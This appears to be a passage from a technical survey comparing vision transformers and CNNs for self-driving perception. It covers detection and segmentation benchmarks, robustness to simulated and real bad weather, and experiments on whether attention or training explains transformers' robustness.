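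Li, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection*, built a detector on an ordinary ViT. Giving the detector feature maps at several resolutions, all computed from the ViT's last layer, raised mAP on COCO from 51.2 to 54.6. They also confined attention to windows in most layers and let information cross between windows at only four points in the network, through either global attention or convolutions. This was sufficient, so the detector needed some way to pass information across the image but did not need to compare every pair of patches in every layer.

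### Real-time detectors in 2025 and 2026

The main rival of the detection transformer is YOLO, a long-running family of fast detectors built mostly from convolutions. Published speeds for the two are hard to compare. *RF-DETR* (2025), which presents a real-time detection transformer, notes that YOLO papers often leave out the time for non-maximum suppression (NMS), and that timings vary because graphics processors slow down when they overheat or reach their power limit.

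Feng and colleagues timed several detectors on the same desktop graphics card, including the time for non-maximum suppression (NMS) where a model needs it. The large versions of RF-DETR and YOLO26 both took 1.97 milliseconds per image. RF-DETR scored 56.5 on COCO and YOLO26 scored 54.3. RF-DETR led by 1.2 points on small objects and 3.6 on large ones. The largest versions of both models took just over 3 milliseconds. RF-DETR again scored higher overall, at 58.6 to 56.9, but YOLO26 was a point better on small objects.

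Other detection transformers do not show this pattern, which resembles the older one between DETR and Faster R-CNN. *Le-DETR* (2026) reports an mAP of 52.9 for both its medium model and YOLOv8-L. The transformer scores 35.4 on small objects against YOLO's 35.5, and 68.6 on large objects against 69.8, but it is faster, at 4.5 milliseconds against 6.5. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) compares the small YOLO26 with two detection transformers, D-FINE-S and DEIM-S. All three score between 48.5 and 49.0 overall and between 65.4 and 65.8 on large objects, but YOLO26 is faster, at 2.5 milliseconds against 3.5.

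So having a transformer in the detector does not guarantee a strong result on large objects. Training data can easily make a difference of this size. When Feng and colleagues first trained their large GTR detector on Objects365, another collection of images with labelled boxes, its score on COCO rose from 55.5 to 58.9, a larger gain than that from YOLO26 to RF-DETR. *RT-DETRv4* (2025) used a pretrained vision foundation model to improve the training of a detection transformer. The large version reached 55.4 at 124 frames per second, compared with 54.7 for DEIM-L and 53.4 for YOLOv13-L, and the change in training did not slow the detector.

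One-to-one matching also distinguishes DETR from YOLO, but it has little to do with context. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) replaced it with a simpler rule based on how much the boxes overlap, and the detector became more accurate and trained faster. *Beyond Hungarian* (Qiu, Li and Long, 2026) dropped explicit matching. Instead, the labelled objects query the decoder's outputs through cross-attention, and the model learns which output belongs to which object. YOLO has moved the other way. YOLO26 includes a one-to-one mode that runs without NMS, so the two families now share much of what once set DETR apart.

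COCO is also an imperfect guide to performance on the road, where small, distant objects matter more. The two families perform most similarly on those objects. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026) tested a detection transformer meant for roadside cameras and on-board computers. Discarding half of the 256 image tokens cut the time per image from 42.8 to 36.2 milliseconds, but mAP, measured at a single overlap threshold of 50%, fell from 94.1 to 89.2. That loss is large for a saving of 6.6 milliseconds, but it cannot be attributed to context alone, because discarding tokens also removes detail.

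### Why segmentation should need context most

A detector can concentrate on the easily recognisable parts of an object, but a segmentation model has to label every pixel, including those in the middle of a blank surface. Road and pavement are often made of the same grey material and are distinguished by the kerb and the position of the buildings. The flank of a bus may look just like that of a truck unless a row of windows or the shape of the cab is also visible. A parked car can split a strip of pavement in two, leaving a small piece that is recognisable only as a continuation of the rest.

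Carion and colleagues found some support for this when they extended DETR to panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates individual objects. They compared DETR with a similar CNN, which they retrained using the same image augmentation. The CNN scored slightly higher on countable objects, with a panoptic quality of 49.2 against 48.2. DETR scored 36.3 against 32.3 on background regions such as sky and grass, and Carion and colleagues suspected that the encoder's global attention explained this lead.

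CNN designers had already spent years finding ways to use wider image context. Dilated convolution spreads a filter's weights apart so that it covers a larger area. PSPNet averages features over large regions and makes the results available at every position, and other networks add a non-local block on top of the backbone. A fair comparison for a segmentation transformer is therefore a CNN that uses one of these methods.

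### SETR and SegFormer on Cityscapes

In *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation from a Sequence-to-Sequence Perspective with Transformers*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2020) replaced the CNN backbone with a ViT. Their model, SETR, keeps one token for each 16 by 16 pixel patch through 24 layers of global attention, and a decoder then enlarges the result in steps. On the Cityscapes validation images, SETR scored 79.3 mIoU, compared with 75.5 for a CNN without a context module. CNNs with context modules were much closer to SETR, with 78.5 for PSPNet, 79.1 for a non-local network and 80.2 for CCNet, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. SETR reached 82.2 when it combined predictions from several image sizes, but CCNet scored higher on the test images, with 81.9 against 81.1.

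Pretraining accounts for much of SETR's lead over the plain CNN. In a shorter training run, SETR scored 78.4 and the CNN scored 73.9. SETR had started from a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained the CNN on the same dataset, its score rose to 76.4, which closed more than half of the gap. Without pretraining, SETR scored 42.3. SETR also had 318 million weights, over four times as many as the CNN.

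The largest version of SegFormer, a model by Xie and colleagues, scored higher than SETR on the Cityscapes validation images, at 84.0, and ran five times faster. The smallest version scored 71.9 at 48 frames per second. Xie and colleagues also plotted the effective receptive field over 100 Cityscapes images. In DeepLabv3+, a leading CNN, it remained fairly small even in the deepest stage. SegFormer's early stages looked just as local, but its last stage drew on much of the input. Features from that last stage alone did not give good results, because the decoder also needed the local features from the earlier stages.

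In these tests, any gain from "global" context came from within at most half the width of the frame. A Cityscapes frame is 2,048 pixels wide, but SETR worked on crops of 768 by 768 pixels and SegFormer on crops of 1,024 by 1,024, so neither model could relate the left edge of the street to the right edge in a single pass.

### Removing the context module

*Global Context Networks* has the cleanest experiment on road scenes. It trains every version on Cityscapes in the same way, using the same CNN backbone (a ResNet-101 with dilated convolutions), and changes only the module between the backbone and the final labelling.

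| Context module | What each position receives | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing extra | 75.4 |
| Non-local block | Its own weighted average of all positions | 77.6 |
| Simplified non-local block | One weighted average, the same for every position | 77.2 |
| Global context block, plain averaging | One plain average, processed further | 77.8 |
| Global context block | One weighted average, processed further | 78.6 |

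Context from the whole crop added two to three points. The non-local block, which is ordinary self-attention, added 2.2 points. Surprisingly, the simplified block added 1.8, even though it gives every position the same summary (second and third rows). It also needed almost no extra computation, whereas the non-local block added about 50 billion operations per image.

A shared summary can indicate that the picture shows a narrow residential street, for example, which makes some labels more likely across the whole image, but it cannot link a particular grey patch to the wheels below it. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from information about the general scene. Links between particular patches, the usual argument for self-attention, contributed little to the score, even though the non-local block did learn different attention patterns for different positions on Cityscapes.

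There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. With stronger image augmentation, DANet, which applies attention both between positions and between feature channels, scored 79.9 and the global context block 79.0. A single module on top of a finished CNN also has fewer opportunities to change the features than attention in every layer of a 24-layer ViT. And better labels on the occasional half-hidden lorry would barely change mIoU.

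*Sparse Spatial Attention Network for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) varied how much of the image each query could attend to. It started from a small CNN, and in its standard setting each query sampled 81 of the 2,401 positions in the feature map. The gain on Cityscapes grew with the number of sampled positions. Adding an average over the whole crop raised mIoU further, from 74.5 to 74.9, so the sampled positions had already captured most of what the average provides.

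Better handling of detail can help as much as global context. *A3-FPN* (2026) improved how segmentation models combine features of different resolutions. On Cityscapes, this raised SegFormer by 2.2 points to 80.8 and Mask2Former by 1.7 points to 81.1, though both models already had long-range attention.

### Current segmentation models

Mask2Former applies DETR's idea to segmentation, with each query producing a class and a mask that marks the pixels belonging to it. Many of the strongest recent systems attach it to a large pretrained ViT and add an adapter, an extra network that supplies finer features. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) showed that much of this added structure is unnecessary. Its model, EoMT, feeds the queries into the ViT itself. On Cityscapes, EoMT roughly matched the mIoU of the full system and ran up to 4.4 times faster. Both systems still process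 each frame as several crops.

A car can save more time by using one backbone for several tasks, which is possible when training leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. *PMT* (2026) tested such a frozen backbone on ADE20K, a general collection of labelled scenes. The backbone was a ViT from DINOv3, a family of models pretrained on unlabelled images. PMT scored 58.5 mIoU at 128 frames per second, while Mask2Former with an adapter scored 58.7 mIoU at 40 frames per second.

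*Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026) compared systems on street images, giving each about ten minutes of computation for training and validation. EoMT with a large DINOv3 backbone scored highest, at 57.6 mIoU. The same backbone with only a linear layer on top scored 52.2, just ahead of Mask2Former at 51.9. The largest SegFormer scored lower than a smaller one, so the short schedule affected the ranking. Even so, the linear layer's result shows how much useful information the pretrained backbone had put in each token, because a linear layer can only classify what is already there.

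Fine detail remains the harder problem for these models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 63.0 mIoU on ADE20K with a frozen backbone of 7 billion weights, level with the best earlier system, but it needed both an adapter and Mask2Former to reach that score. The paper calls ViT backbones a "fundamental problem" for accurate pixel-level labels. A token that represents 16 by 16 pixels can use information from the entire crop and still blur a kerb that runs through its patch.

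## Do transformers cope better with bad weather, darkness and unfamiliar places?

Most published comparisons favour transformers in bad weather, darkness and unfamiliar places, often by a wider margin than in clear weather. On real night-time streets, for example, recent segmentation transformers score between 34 and 58 mIoU, while older CNNs score between 13 and 24. But few of these comparisons match the models in size, age and pretraining, and some results favour CNNs. The answer also depends on how "coping better" is defined.

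### A smaller drop or a higher score

Ranking models by how far their scores fall when conditions get worse can give the opposite order from ranking them by their scores in those conditions.

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three ready-made detectors on 7,481 images from KITTI, a German driving dataset. The study digitally added fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at up to nine strengths and no more than three at a time, for a total of 4,201 conditions. The fog lets through a fraction e^(−0.06sd) of the light from an object d metres away, where s is the fog's strength from 0 to 1. At half strength, 22% of the light from a car 50 metres ahead reaches the camera. A detector passed a condition if its F1 score for vehicles was at least 0.65.

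| Detector | F1, clear | F1, half-strength fog at the darkest setting | Conditions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (mostly convolutional) | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN (CNN) | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L (detection transformer) | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

RT-DETR, a transformer, passed just 12% of all conditions, while YOLO11s passed 72%. RT-DETR started so close to the required score that almost any drop put it below. Testing only in the dark fog would have favored RT-DETR, whose score fell by 0.03 there, compared with 0.14 for YOLO11s.

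The size of this gap depends on the score detectors were required to reach. Li and colleagues set it at 0.65, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached in clear weather, and RT-DETR would have fared better with a lower requirement. They also discarded boxes with confidence below 0.25 for every detector, which may not suit all three equally well. Still, the detectors differed in which conditions they could handle, as well as in overall performance. When Li and colleagues used one detector's measured limits to predict where another would pass, the predictions were wrong 34.5% of the time, compared with 0.95% when they used the detector's own limits, so weather test results for one model are a poor guide to how another will perform.

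### SemSegBench and DetecBench

The broadest comparison is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors in 6,139 evaluations. Some evaluations use adversarial attacks. The others apply common corruptions, a standard set of 15 computer-generated degradations that includes noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and heavy JPEG compression, at the third of five strengths. The benchmark also tests the detectors on corruptions that account for scene depth, so that distant objects disappear into fog before near ones do.

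The benchmark summarises each model by its worst result:

GAM₃ = min over all corruptions c of score(c),

where the 3 is the strength and the score is mIoU or mAP. Suppose a model scores 60 under fourteen corruptions and 10 under the fifteenth. Its average is about 57, but its GAM₃ is 10. This is a sensible thing to ask of a car, which cannot choose its weather, but it also means that a single corruption can decide the result.

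In the benchmark's segmentation tests, models with transformer backbones generalised significantly better than models with CNN backbones. The paper's grouping of models weakens this finding. The paper lists InternImage as a vision transformer and describes it as generalising better than the other models. But InternImage's central operation is a deformable convolution (a small filter that samples from learned positions), not self-attention, so the strongest model in the transformer group is closer to a CNN. The SegFormer and Swin results still favour transformers, but many of the CNN models they were compared with use ResNet, a design from 2015.

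In the detection results, on COCO photographs, Swin backbones clearly beat CNN backbones under corruption, with a similar exception for ConvNeXt-B, which did about as well as they did. ConvNeXt is a CNN from 2022 that copies many of Swin's design choices but keeps convolutions. Using a transformer elsewhere in the detector helped little. DDQ-DETR and Co-DETR, two detection transformers, performed very poorly under corruption when they had a ResNet-50 backbone. Detectors with object queries scored highest on clean images, but they were no more robust than other designs unless they had a large Swin backbone. Robustness correlated only moderately with the number of weights.

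All these detectors had very low worst-case scores. They kept a reasonable part of their accuracy under most corruptions, but failed almost completely under depth-aware fog and two kinds of motion blur, one from sideways or vertical camera movement and one from movement into the scene. Even Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO, which otherwise generalised best, failed under these conditions. A car's front camera moves into the scene whenever the car drives forward, although a short exposure keeps real blur small in good light. Because GAM₃ keeps only the worst result, the lead of transformer backbones in detection comes from comparing models on corruptions where they all failed.

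### Does simulated weather predict real weather?

A companion study by Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked the method on road scenes. It compared how segmentation models trained on Cityscapes scored on Cityscapes images with the 15 artificial corruptions and on ACDC images of real fog, night, rain and snow.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
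|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on artificial images predicted scores on real ones perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation between models that a straight-line prediction explains. This share is 75% for snow, but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. Oddly, artificial frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. It is less surprising that the brightness corruption predicted night performance poorly, because it changes the brightness of a daytime photograph without adding headlights, reflections or dark, noisy regions.

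Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are good enough for comparing models with each other. That is fair for the overall average, but not for fog and night taken separately. Even a high correlation would only help to rank the models, not show that any of them works in snow.

### Segmentation in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

The usual real-weather test is to train a model on the clear-weather images of Cityscapes and run it unchanged on ACDC. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, collected results for three generations of models built to generalise and added those for their own model, SIFR. The table shows the mIoU of a selection of these models, along with a SegFormer that had no special training for generalisation, taken from *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*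 (2026).

| Model | Backbone | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet | ResNet (CNN) | 64.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 24.3 |
| SegFormer-B5 | Transformer | 69.2 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 40.3 |
| CMFormer | Transformer | 77.8 | 67.6 | 64.3 | 33.7 |
| HGFormer | Transformer | 69.9 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 52.7 |
| REIN | Foundation model | 79.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 55.9 |
| SIFR | Two foundation models | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 |

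Every transformer beats the CNN, RobustNet, in every condition, even though RobustNet is the best of the five ResNet models in the comparison at night, in fog and in rain. An ordinary SegFormer beats it by 16 points at night, although RobustNet's designers worked specifically on generalisation. This is better evidence for transformers than the clear-weather results, where CNNs with context modules came within a few points of them.

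The transformers also differ from one another. HGFormer leads CMFormer by 19 points at night but trails it by 8 in fog, so knowing that a model is a transformer is a poor guide to how it will do in a given condition. The CNNs vary too. WildNet, another ResNet model, scores only 12.7 at night and 41.2 in fog, far below RobustNet. The rows run roughly in order of age, from 2021 to 2026, so part of the rise in scores down the table reflects five years of better training methods.

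SIFR's 83.7 in fog is close to what good models score on Cityscapes, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because ACDC's fog images and the Cityscapes test images show different streets. SIFR has the best night score in the comparison, but its average IoU is only 58, which means that misses and false positives make up 42% of the pixels counted for a typical class.

SIFR processes images in crops of 512 by 512 pixels, a quarter of the width of a Cityscapes frame, so its results can't be credited to a view of the whole street. Its features come from CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. SIFR leaves both unchanged and trains only the parts that combine and decode their features. The labelled driving images used to train such a model show only clear weather, but the large image collections used to pretrain its backbones also include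 other conditions.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, note that collections of this kind contain far fewer images of bad weather than of good, and that even with such a backbone, models struggle with snow-covered pavements and with telling sky from buildings on dark nights. Roads, pavements and sky have no distinctive outline, so a model has to recognise them largely by texture, which fog and snow remove. *ICM* lets the model train on ACDC images without their labels and reaches 75.7 mIoU over all four conditions. This is an easier task than the one in the table, so the score does not show that *ICM* is better than SIFR. But its backbone is a ConvNeXt pretrained as part of the DINOv3 family, so a CNN with modern pretraining can also reach the mid-seventies in this weather.

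Transformers can't use one low-computation method of adapting to changing weather. CNNs commonly contain batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages stored during training, and a car could update those averages as conditions change. SegFormer uses layer normalisation, which stores no such averages. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, two methods designed around batch normalisation lowered SegFormer's mean score on ACDC from 56.7 to 55.3 and 54.2. Other methods of adapting during use raised it, to 62.2 at best.

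### Detectors in real bad weather

For detection, recent evidence on real images is split. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) tested YOLOv8, a detection transformer called Co-DETR with a large ViT backbone, and SAM3, a general-purpose foundation model. Across a range of real weather and lighting conditions, YOLOv8 averaged 34.2 mAP, Co-DETR 53.2 and SAM3 56.1. The paper attributes YOLO's lower score to its dependence on local receptive fields, because a model that relies on nearby pixels has little to use once fog or glare has wiped out fine texture.

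This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate it from the effects of model size and pretraining, since Co-DETR's backbone alone has several times as many weights as the largest YOLOv8. The paper also counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, which penalises a detector that finds objects but assigns them low confidence. In the hardest conditions, YOLOv8 fell to 12.9, Co-DETR to 25.6 and SAM3 to 26.8. The transformers scored about twice as high as YOLOv8, but no planner could rely on any of the three. YOLOv8's scores varied least across conditions, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points against Co-DETR's 14.3, because they were low throughout.

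Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, found the opposite ranking. They trained three YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and DETR on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC. Their robustness index divides a detector's average score on ACDC by its score in clear weather. DETR had the lowest index, 0.69, which means it lost about 31% of its accuracy. The largest single drop was 62.9%, at night.

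There are good reasons not to read this as a verdict on transformers:

- All five detectors had 100 training epochs and the same learning rate. The original DETR, which is the version they tested, took 500 epochs on the much larger COCO dataset to match Faster R-CNN.
- The scores give each of four classes equal weight, but the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars. A handful of missed trucks can move the night result by several points.
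- The test images differ from the training images in country and camera as well as weather, and the index charges all of the loss to the weather.

The study shows that detection transformers are not automatically robust. This agrees with the DetecBench results, in which detection transformers with a ResNet-50 backbone performed badly on corrupted images. DETR normally uses the same backbone, so its attention layers receive only the features that the backbone has extracted from the corrupted image.

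### New places

A model can also fail in fine weather because the streets look different, as the CNN of Varma and colleagues did on Indian roads. Bai and colleagues compare newer models, all trained on Cityscapes, on two broader datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary. Mapillary has street images from many cameras and settings.

The best ResNet model, SAW, averaged 56.4 mIoU over Mapillary and BDD100K. The two transformers, HGFormer and CMFormer, averaged 60.2 and 65.2, and the eleven models with foundation-model features averaged between 68.8 and 73.0. HGFormer beat SAW by 7 points on Mapillary but by less than half a point on BDD100K (53.4 against 53.0). The gain from foundation-model features was more consistent, since all eleven models had higher averages than both transformers.

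Bai and colleagues also tested SIFR without the two modules that are the paper's main contribution. This version, which still had both foundation models, averaged 70.9, and the modules added 2.2 points. SIFR therefore had nearly all of its lead over the ResNet models without the modules.

Moving from synthetic training images to real ones is a harder test. Models trained only on GTA5, a set of labelled scenes from a video game, averaged at most 49.3 across three real datasets with a ResNet, 55.1 with CMFormer and 68.6 with SIFR. On Cityscapes, SIFR scored 71.3 without training on any labelled photographs of real streets.

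### Driving in a simulator

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured whether a car would stay on the road, which the scores above do not measure. They used VISTA, a simulator that redraws recorded real drives from wherever the simulated car has steered. A small steering error therefore changes the next image, and errors can build up.

Mallak and Maalouf compared small driving policies, networks that turn one camera image directly into steering and throttle. The basic policies learned from 14 recorded drives on rural roads in summer, in dry weather, by day and among other cars. For the tests, they changed one, two or three of five factors: scene, season, weather, time of day and the kind of road user, which could be animals instead of cars. An episode is a success if it runs for the full 200 steps, or just under seven seconds.

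A fully connected network, whose design doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours, succeeded in 36.9% of episodes in changed conditions. The table shows the results for the other models. In the last three rows, a small ViT works on features from a foundation model that stays unchanged during training.

| Policy | Mean success, changed conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
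|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.4% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| ViT | 57.2% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| ViT, 16 frames | 49.2% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 17 ms |
| DINO features | 84.0% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| CLIP features | 86.4% | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

The ViT beat a CNN of comparable size by 17 percentage points with the same training drives, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons available. However, the ViT took about 2.4 times as long per decision, and nobody knows how a CNN with that much computation would have done. The ViT's lead also shrank from 22 points after one change in conditions to 10 after three. Foundation-model features made a larger difference than switching from a CNN to a ViT, and policies that used them got hardly any worse with additional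 changes in conditions.

The policy with 16 frames is another case in which a small drop is misleading. Its success rate fell from 61.0% in the training conditions to 60.5% after one change. The single-frame ViT fell much further, from 100% to 63.3%, but still succeeded more often.

On average across the models, moving from rural to urban roads reduced success by about 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and rain reduced it by 7%. If the losses from city and darkness were independent, the two together would lower success by about 52%, but the measured drop was 29%, slightly less than for either alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. In contrast, going from spring to summer and from day to night at once reduced success by 81%.

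These interactions may reflect the particular recordings and models as much as light and season. A drop from spring to summer can only be measured with a model trained in spring, and the study's spring model was trained on 5 drives rather than 14. The BLIP-2 policy, trained on rural roads by day, succeeded in 61% of episodes in the city by day but 85% in the city at night. Darkness is unlikely to make driving that much easier. Since VISTA replays real drives, some of the urban daytime routes may be harder than the night ones.

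The choice of training drives mattered too. A ViT trained on five drives in winter snow succeeded 98% of the time after one change, compared with 65% for one trained on five summer drives, although their averages over all conditions were almost equal. The reported gain of 11.8 points from training on 14 drives instead of 5 compares a summer model with a spring model. Between the two summer models, the gain was 4.8 points.

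VISTA runs at 30 frames per second, so a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. The plain ViT can process images that fast, but extracting DINO or CLIP features takes longer, even on the data-centre processors that Mallak and Maalouf used. With BLIP-2, a car at 50 km/h would travel 33 metres before reacting to what it saw. A policy that slow could make only about three decisions in a seven-second episode, so its success rate of 88.5% evidently depends on the simulation pausing while the policy computes.

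## Is attention the reason, or the training?

Transformers often do better than CNNs in unfamiliar conditions. The usual explanation is that self-attention gives them a global view, but other differences could be the reason instead. A typical transformer also cuts the image into large patches, uses different activation and normalisation layers, and trains for longer, often on more images.

### What attention could contribute

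Attention may help by smoothing. An image contains slow changes, such as the shading of the sky (low frequencies), and rapid ones, such as fine texture and sensor noise (high frequencies). Attention outputs a weighted average, and averaging tends to cancel rapid changes. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, found that attention layers mostly reduced the high frequencies in a ViT's features, while the convolutions in a ResNet amplified them. They also added random noise to the test images, one frequency band at a time. High-frequency noise did the most harm to the ResNet, and low-frequency noise did the most harm to the ViT. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) instead removed the high frequencies from the images and found that CNNs depended on them more than ViTs did.

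In driving, this should help with grainy images at night. Fog is harder to predict because it removes fine texture but also adds a smooth veil, a low-frequency change that should hurt a ViT more. Attention can also smooth too much. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) shows mathematically that repeated attention suppresses everything except the part that all tokens share. Real ViTs slow this down by adding each layer's result to the token instead of replacing it, but the smoothing can still remove a thin pole along with the noise.

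Attention might also help because it computes its weights from the image, or because it reaches across the whole image. Park and Kim tested these two properties separately on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, using a ViT that divided each photograph into an 8 by 8 grid of tokens. In some versions, each token could attend only to the nearest 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 tokens, though the weights still depended on the content. The 5 by 5 version beat global attention on both the training and the test images. The 3 by 3 version had a similar test error but was clearly less robust to corruptions. Park and Kim conclude that the benefit comes from content-dependent weights and "not long-range dependency". But a 5 by 5 window already spans more than half the width of the image, so the result may not carry over to a street scene with thousands of tokens.

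A third explanation is that attention groups similar patches, so that patches showing the same object correct a noisy one among them. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, fed random noise into a ViT and a ResNet-50 and measured how much of it remained after each block. The noise faded more in the ViT, and the tokens formed fewer, clearer clusters in the same layers. This shows that grouping and noise reduction occur together, but not that one causes the other.

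Zhou and colleagues also built fully attentional networks (FANs), which apply attention across feature channels as well as across the image. A FAN with 28 million weights had a mean corruption error of 47.7 on ImageNet photographs, where lower is better. That was 11.9 points below a Swin transformer of similar size and 5.5 below ConvNeXt, the modernised CNN. ConvNeXt, which has no attention, did 6.4 points better than Swin.

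### Matching the training recipe

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared small CNNs with much larger transformers that were trained differently. They compared ResNet-50, which has 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, a small ViT with 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and the models reached almost the same accuracy, 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. But on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%.

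Part of this gap came from augmentation, the random alteration of training images. DeiT-S had trained on distorted and blended images, unlike the ResNet. Bai, Mei and colleagues tried different training recipes for the ResNet and kept the best one. This cut DeiT-S's lead from 9.0 points to 5.9 on ImageNet-A, from 9.9 to 4.3 on corrupted images, and from 4.7 to 2.2 on images with misleading textures. They credited the rest to the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture. That is a reasonable conclusion about the architecture as a whole, but it doesn't show that attention is the cause, because a transformer block has other components too.

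A year later, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion, although two of its researchers had also worked on the earlier study. The team gave CNNs three other features of transformers: large patches at the input, wider filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. All the models in the table used the same 300-epoch training recipe and needed similar amounts of computation.

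| Model | Accuracy, clean images | Error, corrupted images | Accuracy, misleading textures | Accuracy, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 9.9 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S (attention) | 79.8 | 42.8 | 16.2 | 29.1 |
| Updated ResNet | 79.7 | 50.1 | 10.6 | 29.1 |
| Updated ResNet, 16-pixel patches | 78.5 | 44.3 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| Updated ResNet, all three changes | 79.4 | 42.3 | 18.6 | 33.0 |

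With all three changes, the CNN matched or beat DeiT-S on every robustness test without any attention. Cutting the image into 16-pixel patches accounted for 5.8 of the 7.8 points gained on corrupted images. The result also held for models about four times as large. However, Wang and colleagues did not include ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S had kept its largest lead, among their main tests.

This experiment doesn't rule out that a wide view helps. With 16-pixel patches, most of the network works on a grid of 14 by 14 positions, and the widest filters cover 11 by 11 of them, so each layer spans most of the image, but with fixed weights. Park and Kim instead kept the content-dependent weights and reduced the reach. Both kinds of model did well, so neither a wide view nor content-dependent weights seem indispensable, at least on small photographs of single objects.

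### ConvNeXt and the texture explanation

ConvNeXt combines many such changes in one CNN. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes it as competitive with transformers that work at several resolutions, despite its simpler design. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared it with ViT and Swin, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Each model kept its own best training recipe, since a shared one can handicap either CNNs or transformers.

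On ImageNet-A, the base version of ConvNeXt scored 52.6%, Swin 49.7% and ViT 24.2%, with 86 to 88 million weights each. Among the larger versions, Swin scored 59.5%, ConvNeXt 58.2% and ViT 47.1%. The two transformers, Swin and ViT, differed from each other far more than Swin differed from ConvNeXt, which is a CNN.

Pinto and colleagues also tested the claim that transformers rely on shape where CNNs rely on texture. They used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted how often each model classified them by shape. The large ViT did so 47% of the time, but the large Swin only 30%, less than the large ConvNeXt (35%) and about the same as an older ResNet (31%). Attention therefore doesn't guarantee a preference for shape.

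In another experiment, the models were trained on pairs of pictures, a handwritten digit beside a photograph, where either half was enough to give the answer. Every model still scored at least 95% when the photographs were then replaced at random, but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digits were. The transformers could attend to both halves but had learned to use only the easier one. A driving model could similarly learn to recognise a crossing by its painted stripes and have little else to identify it by when snow covers them.

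### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 image classifiers, many more than earlier studies did. In one comparison, they paired transformers with CNNs from 2020 or later that were within a million weights of the same size, and balanced the kinds of training. Both groups averaged 81% accuracy on clean images. The transformers kept 69% of that accuracy on corrupted images and the CNNs 62%. On drawings, silhouettes and other unfamiliar kinds of picture, the transformers kept 62% and the CNNs 54%. So transformers still have an advantage over fairly modern CNNs, though Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they had less control over other differences here than in the rest of their study.

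Their results on pretraining suggest where much of the advantage comes from. In separate groups of models trained only on ImageNet, the two families were nearly level:

| Models | Training images | Accuracy kept, corrupted images | Accuracy kept, unfamiliar kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs | ImageNet | 67% | 60% |
| Transformers | ImageNet | 69% | 61% |
| CNNs | ImageNet-21k | 71% | 60% |
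| Transformers | ImageNet-21k | 75% | 69% |

Hesse and colleagues did not match these CNNs to these transformers, so the small differences between the families mean little. Within each family, though, they compared the same designs, and more data made both families more robust to corrupted images but improved only the transformers on unfamiliar kinds of image. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes the same pattern for ordinary accuracy, where the ViT overtakes the ResNet as the pretraining dataset grows. Architecture and training therefore interact, so one cannot neatly separate their effects.

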